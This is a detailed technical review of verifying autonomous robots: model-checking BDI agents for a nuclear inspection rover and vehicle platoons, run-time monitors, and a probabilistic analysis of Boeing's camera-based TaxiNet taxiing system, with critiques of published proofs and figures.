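A clause in the Agent's contract has the form H ⇒ C, meaning that if the inputs satisfy H, the command satisfies C. For AJPF, H and C are translated into statements about the agent, and the clause becomes □(H ⇒ ◇C). The □ is needed because the program keeps running and may meet H many times, and the ◇ because a plan takes several steps to produce its result.

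The translation loses some generality. AJPF's property language cannot express "for every", so Luckcuck and colleagues had to write a separate property for each waypoint. The contract could apply to a store of any size, but the proof covers this rover's 12 waypoints, and a thirteenth would need new properties and another run. The language also handles decimal numbers badly, so they dropped the coordinates. "The rover is at waypoint 4" became "the agent believes that it is going to waypoint 4 and that the move succeeded".

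The contract requires the rover to move on after a safe inspection. For waypoint 4, with `move_succeeded` standing for the message from the navigation software, the property is:

□((B going(4) ∧ B move_succeeded ∧ ¬B danger_red ∧ ¬B danger_orange ∧ ¬B going(0)) ⇒ ◇B going(5))

Whenever the agent believes it has arrived at waypoint 4, does not believe there is danger, and is not heading for the door, it will eventually believe it is going to waypoint 5.

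The contract has a further condition, that the rover has already inspected waypoint 4. Luckcuck and colleagues left it out and describe the result as more general. But including it would have made the property trivially true, whatever the program did next, because the agent never believes both `going(4)` and `inspected(4)`. The program deletes the first belief before it inspects and records the second afterwards.

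Without the condition, however, the property is too strong. Suppose the rover arrives at waypoint 4 with no sign of danger, inspects, and gets a red reading. The agent correctly heads for the door and never believes that it is going to waypoint 5, which violates the property. The property can hold only if the agent acquires no danger belief between the inspection and the next move. Either the beliefs supplied in this check excluded that case, or the printed property differs from the one the team ran. This case matters because an inspection is when a rover would discover radiation.

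The series of properties also has a flaw at its start. It runs from waypoint 0 to waypoint 11, with a separate property for the return from waypoint 12. For waypoint 0, the condition requires the agent to believe `going(0)` and not to believe it. No state satisfies both, so the property holds vacuously for every program, including one that never moves the rover. The flaw matters little, because without the contradiction the property would require the agent to send the rover to waypoint 1 again whenever it reached the door, and the program rightly does nothing there. The agent's initial goal already covers the first trip.

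Luckcuck and colleagues found a more interesting problem themselves, in the clause that requires the rover to inspect each waypoint it reaches. Their first version ended in ◇D inspect, where D means that the agent's most recent action was the one named. The program's `inspect` action does not include a waypoint number. The agent could therefore skip waypoint 4, inspect waypoint 5, and satisfy the property for both. The team added a version that requires the agent eventually to believe that it has inspected the waypoint in question. (The printed formula has "inspect" where it evidently means `inspected(i)`.)

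The repair works for this program because the agent records the belief immediately after the action, in the same plan. It would not catch a program that recorded `inspected(4)` without inspecting anything. Giving the action a waypoint number, as the contract does, would let the checker examine the action itself.

The exit clause has the same weakness. It becomes □(B danger_red ⇒ ◇B going(0)), with a matching formula for orange. The agent records the belief `going(0)` just before it sends the move command, so a program that recorded the belief but never sent the command would pass.

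### A second agent under the same contract

Luckcuck and colleagues also wrote a replacement for the agent in Dafny, a programming language that lets programmers write assumptions and guarantees alongside the code. Dafny's verifier translates them into logical formulas for an automatic theorem prover, Z3. The team supplied loop invariants, and Z3 completed the proofs. Because Dafny can express "for every", one guarantee covers all the waypoints, and the researchers say they could remove the fixed number of waypoints with small changes. However, Dafny lacks the temporal operators, and a programmer would have to rewrite the algorithm by hand as a ROS node, whereas the Gwendolen agent can control the robot directly.

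The exercise was meant to show that components are interchangeable. The rules for combining contracts use only the Agent's guarantee, G<sub>A</sub>, so any program that satisfies G<sub>A</sub> can replace the agent without a new derivation.

As printed, the Dafny guarantees are weaker than G<sub>A</sub>. After a green reading at waypoint 4, the contract requires a move to waypoint 5, but the Dafny version requires only a move to some waypoint, so a rover that went back to waypoint 3 would satisfy the Dafny version. The code calls a function to find the next waypoint, so it may well behave correctly, but the stated guarantee does not ensure this.

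The Dafny agent also returns a list of commands, and its guarantees require only that the right command appears somewhere in the list. This happens to remove the contract's conflict over an uninspected waypoint with an orange status, because a list can contain both "inspect" and "go to the door". The guarantees don't specify the order of these two commands.

The Gwendolen properties differ from the contract in other ways, so the two agents satisfy different readings of it. Luckcuck and colleagues say the contract guides each verification but has no formal link to it. That makes it easy to choose a suitable tool for each component, but weakens the case for exchanging components freely. An engineer who wants to swap the agents would have to check that both proofs imply the same G<sub>A</sub>.

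### What the agent believes and what is true

All the Gwendolen properties concern the agent's records and actions, so proving them shows what the agent does given its beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are true. If the sensor reports green beside a leaking drum, the agent drives to the next waypoint without violating any property.

Dennis and colleagues argue for this division of labour. For a program that replaces a pilot or driver, they consider the most important question to be whether it ever deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. In symbols, they replace □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", with □B¬bad, "the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening". They also point out that nobody can model the real world exactly. An engineer who tries to prove □¬bad has to build a model of the surroundings, and even the model's builders may overlook the assumptions hidden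 in its code. They say it is better to prove what the agent does and to state any assumptions about the world openly, as formulas.

They demonstrate this with a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. AJPF proves that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it eventually believes that it has visited every square. The researchers then add their assumptions:

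- The robot believes it sees the person if and only if they are in the same square.
- The robot believes it is in a square if and only if it is there.
- The person does not move.

An automatic theorem prover derives from these assumptions that the robot eventually finds the person. Without the last assumption, the proof fails because the person might always be somewhere else. A reader can immediately see what the conclusion depends on, which would be much harder with a detailed simulation.

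The checker tries false beliefs as well as true ones, so a perception error cannot invalidate the proof about the agent. An engineer can replace a sensor without verifying the decisions again, as long as the new sensor can't produce beliefs that the old one couldn't.

But the theorem assumes correct sensors, and for a robot that relies on learned perception, that assumption is most of the difficulty in verifying it. What the sensors report must match what is true exactly and at every moment. A simple threshold on a good radiation sensor might come close, but no camera with a neural network does. If the network ever misses a person, the assumption is false and the theorem supports no conclusion, not even a probabilistic one. Dennis and colleagues recognise the difficulty for satellite manoeuvres, which cannot always succeed, and suggest combining their proofs with probabilities.

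An agent that never believes "this is dangerous" also never "deliberately" chooses anything dangerous. Uber's software in Tempe did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so a decision-maker that relied on its predictions could have always met this standard. Someone must therefore also specify which evidence has to produce which belief. The Radiation Sensor's two thresholds do this for the rover, but cameras have no equivalent.

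### Joining decisions to deadlines in a vehicle platoon

AJPF properties can express "eventually" but not "within 90 seconds". In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) needed to express deadlines for a platoon, a line of vehicles in which a person drives the first and the rest follow automatically. Each vehicle has a Gwendolen agent that decides when to join or leave. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends the leader a request. The leader's agent tells the vehicle behind the chosen place to open a gap of about 17 metres, and agrees to the request once the gap exists. The joining vehicle's driver then changes lane by hand, and that vehicle's agent switches on automatic speed control and, once within 20 metres of the vehicle ahead, automatic steering.

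With AJPF, the team proved that if a vehicle never believes it has received the leader's agreement, it never starts to change lane. The proof also rules out an agent that starts to change lane too early and receives the agreement later. The checker explores the run that is identical up to the lane change but in which the agreement never comes, and such an agent would violate the property in that run.

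For the whole platoon they used Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks. They drew the automata by hand for a leader and three other vehicles. Uppaal confirmed that whenever a vehicle has received an agreement, the gap is open.

A theorem combines the two kinds of result. For two vehicles, let V₁ and V₂ be their controls, A₁ and A₂ their agents, and C the communications. A prime marks a simplified version, and ‖ means "running together with".

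1. V₁′ ‖ A₁ ‖ C′ satisfies the agent properties, by AJPF.
2. V₂′ ‖ A₂ ‖ C′ satisfies the agent properties, by AJPF.
3. V₁ ‖ A₁′ ‖ C ‖ A₂′ ‖ V₂ satisfies the timing properties, by Uppaal.
4. Therefore V₁ ‖ A₁ ‖ C ‖ A₂ ‖ V₂ satisfies both.

The simplified controls and communications have no time limits, so a message that originally took at most three seconds now arrives eventually. The simplified versions allow everything the originals allow and more, so whatever AJPF proves about them also holds for the originals. The simplified agents have no beliefs or goals, only the messages and commands that pass in and out. This is harmless if the agent's reasoning takes negligible time and no property mixes beliefs with deadlines. The team's properties meet the second condition.

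The simplified agent is the step that deserves the most suspicion, because a person drew it. Kamali and colleagues extracted formulas that describe its behaviour, apart from timing, and checked them on the real agent code. Dennis adds that the simplified agent does not handle unexpected events, such as an agreement that nobody requested. The timing results therefore apply when the leader and the radio links behave as the Uppaal model describes.

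The agent's beliefs may also be false. The AJPF result concerns an agreement that the agent believes it has received, while the Uppaal result concerns one that the leader has sent. Together they show that no vehicle changes lane without a gap only if we assume that false agreements never reach the agent. A faulty or malicious transmitter would violate that assumption without invalidating either proof.

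Uppaal also showed that every completed join takes between 50 and 90 seconds. The team estimated 15 to 25 seconds for changing lane and 5 to 15 seconds each for opening the gap, closing up to the vehicle ahead and returning to normal spacing. These estimates add up to 30 to 70 seconds, so the model must contain further delays, or one of the printed figures is wrong.

*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) later added reasoning about space. To change lanes, a vehicle first claims space in the new lane, then turns the claim into a reservation if it decides the change is safe.

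### The cost in states and time

Checking a real program is much slower than checking a diagram, as the platoon shows. The published figures below come from different programs, properties and computers, so only their rough sizes are comparable.

| Check | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite agent, no thruster can break | 33 | 10 seconds |
| Satellite agent, one thruster can break | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
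| Satellite agent, any of three thrusters can break | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| Cruise-control agent, every combination of beliefs | 4,906 | 32 minutes |
| Cruise-control agent, with assumptions about the driver | 1,677 | 8 minutes |
| Platoon agent, in AJPF | Not stated | About 12 hours |
| Platoon of four vehicles, in Uppaal | Not stated | Under 3 seconds |

These state counts are small. For the household robot Care-O-bot, an ordinary model checker took seconds to explore nearly eight times as many states as the largest of these checks did. AJPF is slow because it executes the Gwendolen interpreter to get from one state to the next. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of possible beliefs. The satellite check without failures involved two incoming beliefs, which allow four combinations, while the check with three breakable thrusters involved eight, which allow 256.

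The computation that verification requires can determine what goes into the robot. Kamali and colleagues wanted the platoon agent to keep a safe formation when messages were delayed, and to dissolve the platoon if the delays became too serious. When they added these two procedures, AJPF could no longer verify any property. They left the procedures out of the verified program, although a vehicle on a real motorway would need them.

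Engineers can shorten verification by ruling out some combinations of beliefs. The cruise-control agent in Dennis's account can receive four beliefs: it is safe to accelerate, the car has reached the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. These make 16 combinations, or 12 if the driver never presses both pedals at once. With the further assumption that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, the check took about a quarter of the time.

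The proof then depends on the driver's behaviour, so Dennis's team generates both the substitute environment and a run-time monitor from the same description of the assumptions. To test this, they removed the software's ability to override a driver who accelerated dangerously. The altered agent failed the full check but still passed the one that takes less computation. In a motorway simulation, the monitor correctly reported that the driver had broken the assumption.

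### When the agent learns

Researchers now put machine learning inside BDI agents as well as around them. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) reports that dozens of new frameworks appear each year, and classifies them by whether the learned model serves the agent's beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. Whether a proof about the agent's decisions still holds depends largely on which of these the model serves.

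Learned beliefs weaken verification the least. If a network determines whether to add `danger_red`, a check that covered every combination of beliefs still holds, because the network can only produce inputs that the checker has already tried. A check that excluded some combinations is less reliable, since a network may well add two beliefs that an engineer thought incompatible. If a language model adds beliefs as free text, there is no finite list of inputs to try.

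Suppose instead that the plans stay fixed but a learned model chooses among those whose guards hold. The proof for the agent with an obstacle and a path no longer holds, because it relied on the programmer's priorities and the model might choose the path. The rover avoids this problem because its plan for visiting the next waypoint does not apply while the agent believes there is danger, so the model cannot choose it. Engineers who expect to add learning later would do better to put safety conditions in the guards than in the order of the plans. They can then check the program with every applicable plan as a possible choice, though this adds states to check.

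Learned plans are harder to verify because they change the program that the proof covered. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) confine learning to narrow tasks such as vision and leave the main decisions to a BDI agent with plans written beforehand. They expect their design to suit agents that also learn new plans, as long as the component that explains the robot's decisions can read them. Readable plans make it possible to verify the enlarged program, but the check still has to be run after each change. At 12 hours a run, that might be acceptable for a rover that learns one plan a month, but not for a robot whose language model writes a new plan for each request.

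Keeping the old safety plans unchanged is not enough either. Suppose the rover learns a plan that records `going(0)` without sending a move command. When `danger_red` arrives, the exit plan does not run, because its guard requires that the agent does not already believe it is going to the door. The rover stays beside the radiation source. Yet □(B danger_red ⇒ ◇B going(0)) is still true, so rerunning AJPF on that property would not reveal the fault.

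## The other components of rovers: tests, hand proofs and run-time monitors

A model checker can run a BDI agent because the agent is a short program with explicit beliefs. Engineers need other methods to check the software that a rover uses to see, estimate its position, drive and take measurements. They still start from contracts, but their evidence varies widely in strength and sometimes concerns a different property from the one in the contract.

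### A contract for a vision component

*Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics* (Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues, 2019) outlines a planetary rover with four components in sequence. Vision interprets camera images, Planner proposes routes, Plan Reasoning Agent picks the shortest, and Hardware Interface sends commands to the motors. The paper writes the agent's contract as formulas but gives only placeholder symbols, A₁ and G₁, for Vision's.

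Cardoso and colleagues gave their equivalent component, Detection, a contract with real content. They assume a function obstacle(x, y), which is true when an obstacle stands at that point of the real or simulated grid. With it, the guarantee that Detection reports every real obstacle becomes roughly this, for every point of the grid:

obstacle(x, y) ⇒ (x, y) ∈ Obstacles

where Obstacles is the set of points that Detection outputs. Detection also outputs the rover's own position, which must lie inside the grid and away from any obstacle.

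The formula refers to the scene rather than the image, so a tester who has arranged the scene can check the output against it. A proof would still have to connect the pixels to obstacle(x, y).

The formula rules out missed obstacles but allows false alarms. Planner, as Cardoso and colleagues describe it, assumes the converse, that every point in Obstacles contains an obstacle. Taken literally, Detection's guarantee does not imply Planner's assumption, so the rule for chaining contracts fails. Replacing ⇒ with "exactly when" would make the guarantee imply the assumption, but it would require a detector that never misses an obstacle or raises a false alarm.

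Farrell and colleagues list which kinds of method suit each component:

| Component | Testing | Testing in simulation | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Yes | No | No |
| Planner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan Reasoning Agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware Interface | Yes | Yes | No |

The table shows which methods engineers might use, but neither paper reports testing a vision component. Cardoso and colleagues' table allows only ordinary testing for Detection, although in the text they also propose testing it in simulation.

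Farrell and colleagues count nine "yes" entries out of twelve and call this 75% confidence in the verification of the whole rover. The number is hard to defend because leaving Vision out of the table would raise it to 8/9, or 89%, without improving the rover's vision. The score also gives all components equal weight, even though every route depends on Vision's output. Cardoso and colleagues kept the table a year later but gave no score.

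Testing can support a weaker claim than the contract, which allows Detection no misses. If Detection misses nothing in 300 scenes chosen at random from the conditions in which the rover will work, testers can say with 95% confidence that it misses something in fewer than about 1% of such scenes.

### Checking the inspection rover's remaining nodes

The inspection rover in the nuclear store has no camera, so its remaining nodes are ordinary software. Luckcuck and colleagues used a different method for each.

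Localisation must give exactly one estimated position. The team read the code and found that the node's message format can hold only one position at a time, which is enough for the clause as written. But they also take the clause to mean that sensor noise should not shift the estimate while the rover stands still, which the message format does not ensure. Their simulation could not have tested this because its sensors have no noise. For a regulator, they suggest driving a physical robot around a safe test area and checking that its estimate settles within a set time.

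For Radiation Sensor, they wrote a proof by hand in Hoare logic. In this logic, {P} S {Q} means that if P is true before program S runs, Q is true when it finishes. They modelled the node as a small program with two steps. The first step copies radiation_at(i), the radiation level at waypoint i, into a variable called input. The second step has three branches, which set the output to green for an input below 120, to orange for one from 120 up to 250, and to red for anything higher.

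The proof that a low reading gives green, {radiation_at(i) < 120} S {output = green}, goes like this:

1. After the first step, input < 120.
2. In the first branch, the program sets the output to green, as required.
3. To reach either of the other branches, the input would have to be both below 120 and at least 120. That is impossible, so those branches cannot produce a wrong colour.

The proofs for orange and red follow the same pattern. All this reasoning is correct, but it applies to a model of the node, not to the code that runs on the rover.

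The proofs also leave out the part of the contract that requires Radiation Sensor to mark waypoint i as inspected. The Agent's contract relies on that mark before the rover moves on. Luckcuck and colleagues say a fourth proof, which shows that the program's input is the radiation level at waypoint i, corresponds to this requirement. But the program has no variable that records an inspection, so all four proofs could hold without any waypoint being marked.

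The thresholds are also inconsistent. The contract and the main text use 120 and 250, while the full proofs in the appendix use 10 and 20. The argument works for any two thresholds in ascending order, so it remains valid. But the program in the appendix would report red for a reading of 90, which the contract requires the node to report as green, and no step in the method compares the program with the contract.

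The team tested the Navigation node in simulation. In each run, a test agent chose a random accessible point in the store, drove the rover there and stopped. The team then compared the goal with the rover's true position in the simulator. Over 47 runs, the error averaged 21.4 cm and ranged from 8 to 43 cm. The team had set a tolerance of 25 cm in `move_base`, the package that drives the rover, and concluded that the node meets its contract.

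The worst run contradicts that conclusion, because the rover stopped 43 cm from its goal. Even if the tolerance applied separately to the x and y coordinates, it would allow an error of at most about 35 cm. If this was the only failure, and failures are independent, a mission of 13 moves has about a one in four chance of including at least one stop outside the tolerance. An error of 43 cm may well be harmless in a large store, but then the engineers should justify a wider tolerance.

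The reported standard deviation, 4 mm, cannot be right either. The best and worst runs alone make it at least √((13.4² + 21.6²)/47), or about 3.7 cm. The team may have meant 4 cm, which is just above that minimum. The error matters because the team uses the 4 mm figure to argue that the rover nearly always stops about 21 cm from its goal.

The experiment also tested a different property from the one in Navigation's contract, because it compared the commanded position with the true position rather than the estimated one. In a way this is better, since it tests Localisation and Navigation together, but it doesn't check the contract's clause. Read literally, that clause requires the commanded and estimated positions to be equal, whereas `move_base` accepts any position within 25 cm, so the node breaks its contract on almost every trip. An engineer should add the tolerance to the contract and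 then test the revised clause.

### Four methods on a simulated Curiosity rover

A team on Earth makes most of the decisions for NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars, and a message takes between 4 and 24 minutes to arrive. In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) used a Gwendolen agent to make those decisions for a simulated Curiosity. The simulated rover patrols waypoints A, B and C, skips any with high radiation, and must keep its arm and mast closed in strong wind.

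The agent's commands pass through pairs of ROS programs, one pair each for the wheels, arm and mast. In each pair, a client forwards the agent's instruction as a goal and a server carries it out. The team applied a different method to each part of this arrangement:

| Part | Method | Example of a property |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The model checker AJPF | After commanding a move to A, the agent eventually believes it is at A. |
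| Interface between agent and environment | The program verifier Dafny | The agent takes no action unless the wheels, arm and mast are all ready. |
| Clients and servers | A model in CSP, checked with the tool FDR4 | A client that sends a goal eventually receives a result. |
| Assumptions about the environment | Run-time monitors | Wind speed and radiation are positive, and if both are below 5 the environment counts as "fine". |

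Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP) is a notation that describes programs by the sequences of events they take part in. It suits message passing, which AJPF cannot check because AJPF handles only agent programs.

Nobody proved that the CSP property provides what the AJPF property depends on, though these results appear to fit together. Unless the agent simply records its own arrival, it can come to believe that it is at A only if something reports that the move has finished. The CSP model shows that a result eventually comes back from the wheels, but that result may report failure. Cardoso and colleagues leave it to future work to link the results.

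The Dafny proof uses a simplified model of the environment, and the monitor checks whether the running simulation satisfies that model's constraints. If it reports a violation, the engineers know that the proof no longer applies.

### What connects a contract to its evidence

The contracts for the inspection rover were meant to provide the missing connection, but they are linked only informally to each verification method, as the two versions of the agent showed. Luckcuck and colleagues argue that a formal link is often difficult or impossible, and that the person verifying a node is best placed to choose how to verify it.

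The first of those reasons is persuasive for a vision component. If every method had to produce a proof in first-order logic, engineers would have to leave the camera out or pretend that a set of tests was a proof. The reason is much weaker for Radiation Sensor, because its contract is already a formula about numbers, and a tool could take the thresholds and required outputs from it.

Because the link is informal, each engineer can verify a slightly different property and still record the clause as verified. The arm of the Curiosity rover is another example. Luckcuck and colleagues later wrote a contract that requires the arm's server always to return the result "true", meaning that the arm has moved as instructed. The earlier CSP checks show that the client receives a result, but not that the result is "true". In this respect they establish less than the contract, although Luckcuck and colleagues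 present them as more detailed. A jammed arm whose server reported failure would pass the CSP checks but violate the contract.

A formal link would require each method's result to be written in the language of the contract, so that a tool could check whether the result implies the clause. For a set of tests, the result would have to include the conditions tested and the remaining uncertainty. The later case of an emergency braking system uses a framework that records how such pieces of evidence combine.

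### Generating monitors from contracts

Luckcuck and colleagues add run-time monitors as a safety net. Their tool Vanda produces two files from each contract. One lists the topics to observe, and the other contains the guarantees, written in the Runtime Monitoring Language, which is suited to checking a sequence of events. A separate tool, ROSMonitoring, then creates a monitor as an additional ROS node. The monitor sends each message to a program called an oracle, which compares it with the guarantees. If the oracle finds a violation, the monitor publishes an error message that the rest of the system can react to.

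Vanda translates an implication "if p then q" into "not p, or q". The Agent's guarantee that it inspects any uninspected waypoint therefore becomes:

(¬at(x, y) ∨ ¬wayP(x, y, i) ∨ inspected(i) ∨ command(inspect, i))*

The star means that the condition must hold at every event. The translation drops the "eventually", whose failure no monitor could detect, so the new condition is stricter than the contract. If a message shows the rover at waypoint 4 before the Agent has had time to issue its command, the monitor can report a violation even though the contract allows the delay.

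The printed specification contains a more serious error. The Agent's contract requires a move to the next waypoint only if the rover has inspected the current one, but the printed translation omits that condition. If the rover arrives at waypoint 4, which it has not yet inspected, with a green status left over from waypoint 3, one part of the specification requires a move and another requires an inspection. With the intended meaning of "for every waypoint", the monitor therefore reports a violation whatever the Agent does. The team's working monitor may differ from the printed one. Their experiment measured how much time the monitors took, which would not reveal such an error.

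### Why the monitors check only guarantees

Vanda ignores the assumptions in a contract. For connected nodes, the rules for combining contracts already require a proof that one node's guarantee implies the next node's assumption, so Luckcuck and colleagues consider checking the assumption again redundant. Skipping this check also saves computation.

The team recognises that this reasoning does not cover assumptions about the outside world. When a guarantee fails, their monitors cannot distinguish a faulty node from one that has received input outside its assumptions. A failed assumption can also go unnoticed. Radiation Sensor assumes a reading of zero or more, and its guarantee specifies a colour only for such readings. If a broken sensor returns −5, the guarantee allows any colour, and the modelled program outputs green. The rover continues as if the waypoint were safe, and the monitor detects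 no violation. A check on this assumption would catch the fault, much as the Curiosity monitors check that radiation is positive.

Monitoring the Agent required extra work because it runs outside ROS, and the monitors can read only messages on ROS topics. The team changed the system to publish some of the Agent's internal information, such as its belief about which waypoint the rover is at. This made the Agent's decisions observable without changing them.

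### The cost of watching and intervening

Luckcuck and colleagues timed a patrol in which the rover finds dangerous radiation at waypoint 7 and returns to the door. The difference between the average times with and without monitors, over 30 runs, was negligible. However, the rover spends most of a patrol driving, which would hide small delays, and the monitors only recorded messages without holding them up.

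A monitor can also intervene. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends ROSMonitoring to ROS 2 actions, which handle long tasks such as driving to a goal. In one simulation, a mobile robot has to carry a box five metres but receives a request to open its gripper after two metres. Without the monitor, it drops the box. With the monitor, which detects that the robot is still driving and blocks the request, the robot delivers the box. When the monitor rejects a request, the protocol requires it to notify the sender, which would otherwise wait indefinitely. If the robot has already accepted a task, blocking its progress messages is not enough, and the monitor must send a cancellation.

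This control adds delay because each message waits for the oracle's answer. In a stress test with very short computing tasks, Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured a median slowdown of 6.5 times. The median added time per action was about 5 milliseconds for the shortest tasks and 17 milliseconds for the longest, even though the oracle approved everything without evaluating a property. Delays of that size would add less than half a second in total to the inspection rover's 25 or so commands, but they could be unacceptable in a component that makes many rapid decisions.

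A monitor that combines several topics can also receive their messages in the wrong order. Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *ROSMonitoring 2.0*, monitored a drone's battery supervisor, whose status reports often reached the monitor before the battery readings on which they were based. The monitor wrongly reported violations in every run. They fixed this by holding messages until every monitored channel had at least one waiting, then releasing the oldest. All the verdicts were then correct, but some messages waited a long time for a channel that was rarely used. The inspection rover avoids the problem because all its monitored information arrives on a single topic.

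### When no message contains the truth

A monitor can check only what the messages contain, but Detection's guarantee refers to obstacle(x, y), the true state of the world. A simulator can supply that state, but no topic carries it on a working rover, which is why the rover needs Detection.

Suppose glare hides a barrel from the camera, and the planned route runs through the barrel. A monitor can check that the reported position lies inside the grid and that the route avoids the reported obstacles. Both checks would pass, and the rover would still hit the barrel. The Navigation experiment has the same limitation, because the team could measure the 43 cm error only by using the rover's true position, which the simulator provided.

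Engineers can add indirect checks. A monitor might report an obstacle that disappears from one frame to the next, or a disagreement between the camera and a distance sensor. These checks catch some errors, but the first misses errors that the network makes consistently across frames, and the second works only if the distance sensor is correct.

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, give a separate safety system the power to stop the robot. A small Gwendolen agent reads lidar distances and must stop the robot whenever it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The researchers used AJPF to verify the agent and Dafny to verify its integration, then tested the robot in simulation and in a laboratory. Such an agent could stop a robot whose camera had missed a barrel, without anyone having to verify the camera's network. But the guarantee covers only obstacles the robot detects, and the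 researchers exclude low-level sensor processing from the verification. In their prototype, the safety agent reads the same lidar topic as the navigation software it supervises, so neither would detect an obstacle missing from that topic.

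## An aircraft taxiing by camera: replacing the network with measured error probabilities

Testers who take pictures from known positions know the true state, which a run-time monitor has no access to, so they can measure how often a camera's network is wrong, and in which direction. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) put such measurements into a model of the whole closed loop and calculated how often the errors would cause a safety violation. They studied an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway.

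The system's neural network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and takes a colour image of 360 × 200 pixels from a camera on the aircraft. It outputs the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its heading relative to the line in degrees. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. The safety requirements are that the aircraft stays within 8 metres of the line and never points more than 35 degrees away from it, an angle from which it would be hard to manoeuvre back. On 11,108 test images from Boeing, the network's average error was about 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees. Whether the aircraft would stay on the taxiway depends on where the errors occur and what the controller does next, which these averages don't measure.

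### A table in place of the camera and the network

An ordinary model checker would need a model of the camera, a rule that turns the aircraft's position into an image. But the same position gives different images in different light and weather, and the checker would then have to push all of them through a large network. Păsăreanu and colleagues avoid both problems by treating the camera and the network as one component. Its input is the true state of the aircraft, its output is the reported state, and a table of probabilities describes it completely:

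α(s, r) = the probability that the network reports r when the true state is s

This table is a probabilistic abstraction. Its size depends on the number of states, not the size of the network. Engineers can fill it in by running the network on labelled images, without examining the network's internals.

A finite table needs a finite number of states, so the team divided positions and headings into classes. The aircraft is in the centre if it is within 1.6 metres of the line, left or right from there to 4.8 metres, and far left or far right from there to 8 metres. Its heading is straight within about 11.7 degrees, and otherwise left or right. The team then counted how the network classified each test image. Engineers who evaluate classifiers routinely make such a count, which they call a confusion matrix. For heading it looks like this:

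| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the probabilities. For a straight heading they are 4,748/7,035 = 0.675, 2,139/7,035 = 0.304 and 148/7,035 = 0.021. The other rows give 0.043, 0.957 and 0 for a left heading, and 0.377, 0.107 and 0.516 for a right heading.

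The network recognises a left heading far better than a right one, perhaps because of where the camera sits. It reported 211 of the 1,972 right headings as left, and a controller that acts on such a report steers the wrong way. These errors contradict the remark by Păsăreanu and colleagues that the network makes no "blatant" errors, such as confusing positions left and right of the line. It did confuse those positions too, but in only 8 images.

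The position table comes from the same images. Its reports appear here in three groups, because the controller treats "left" and "far left" alike, and likewise on the right:

| True position | Reported centre | Reported left or far left | Reported right or far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 0.382 | 0.618 | 0 |
| Left | 0.627 | 0.372 | 0.001 |
| Centre | 0.842 | 0.010 | 0.148 |
| Right | 0.339 | 0.001 | 0.660 |
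| Far right | 0.240 | 0 | 0.760 |

Using separate tables for position and heading assumes that their errors are independent. The team made this simplification knowingly and points out that a single table for both would be more precise.

### Two decisions by hand

The controller in the published model follows nine rules:

| Reported position | Heading reported left | Heading reported straight | Heading reported right |
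|---|---|---|---|
| Left or far left | Turn right | Turn right | Straight on |
| Centre | Turn right | Straight on | Turn left |
| Right or far right | Straight on | Turn left | Turn left |

The aircraft's movement is also simple. If it points straight, a turn shifts its heading and position by one class in the direction of the turn. If it points right, a left turn straightens it, steering straight moves its position one class further right, and another right turn takes its heading past 35 degrees, which is a violation. The same rules apply in reverse if it points left.

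Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre with a straight heading. The probability of each command is the sum over the reports that lead to it:

- Straight on: 0.842 × 0.675 + 0.010 × 0.021 + 0.148 × 0.304 = 0.614
- Turn right: 0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.675 + 0.010 × 0.304 = 0.266
- Turn left: 0.842 × 0.021 + 0.148 × 0.675 + 0.148 × 0.021 = 0.121

So the controller takes the correct action about 61% of the time. In about 4.5% of cases, it does so only because the network makes two errors that cancel out, placing the aircraft right of the line but pointing left.

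A heading violation needs at least two decisions. After a wrong right turn, the aircraft is right of the line and points right. It turns right again with probability 0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × 0.377 + 0.001 × 0.107 = 0.0368. After a wrong left turn, the probability of another left turn is only 0.001 × 0.043 = 0.00004. The total is therefore:

0.266 × 0.0368 + 0.121 × 0.00004 = 0.0098

or about 1%. Leaving the taxiway takes at least three decisions. The likeliest route is a wrong right turn followed by two failures to correct it, with probability 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172, or about 0.009. The corresponding route on the left is over a hundred times less likely.

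Nearly all the danger comes from the network's poor recognition of right headings, which an average accuracy figure could not have shown. Boeing would therefore gain most from more training images of aircraft pointing right. For longer runs, the team used PRISM, a model checker for systems with probabilities, which handled a 30-step run in under a tenth of a second.

### Rejecting doubtful images

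Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that examines the network's internal values for each image and rejects those on which the network will probably be wrong. To find the guard's rules, they ran 5,554 other images through the network and searched the last layers for patterns that occurred only when the output was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One rule, a combination of eight conditions on individual neurons, matched 755 of these images. When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts.

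The guard accepts 82.1% of the test images, and the team built new tables from only those images. The last row below gives the result of repeating the hand calculation with the new tables.

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Images accepted | 11,108 | 9,125 |
| Position class correct | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading class correct | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Right heading reported as left | 10.7% | 4.8% |
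| Heading violation within two decisions | 0.0098 | 0.0043 |

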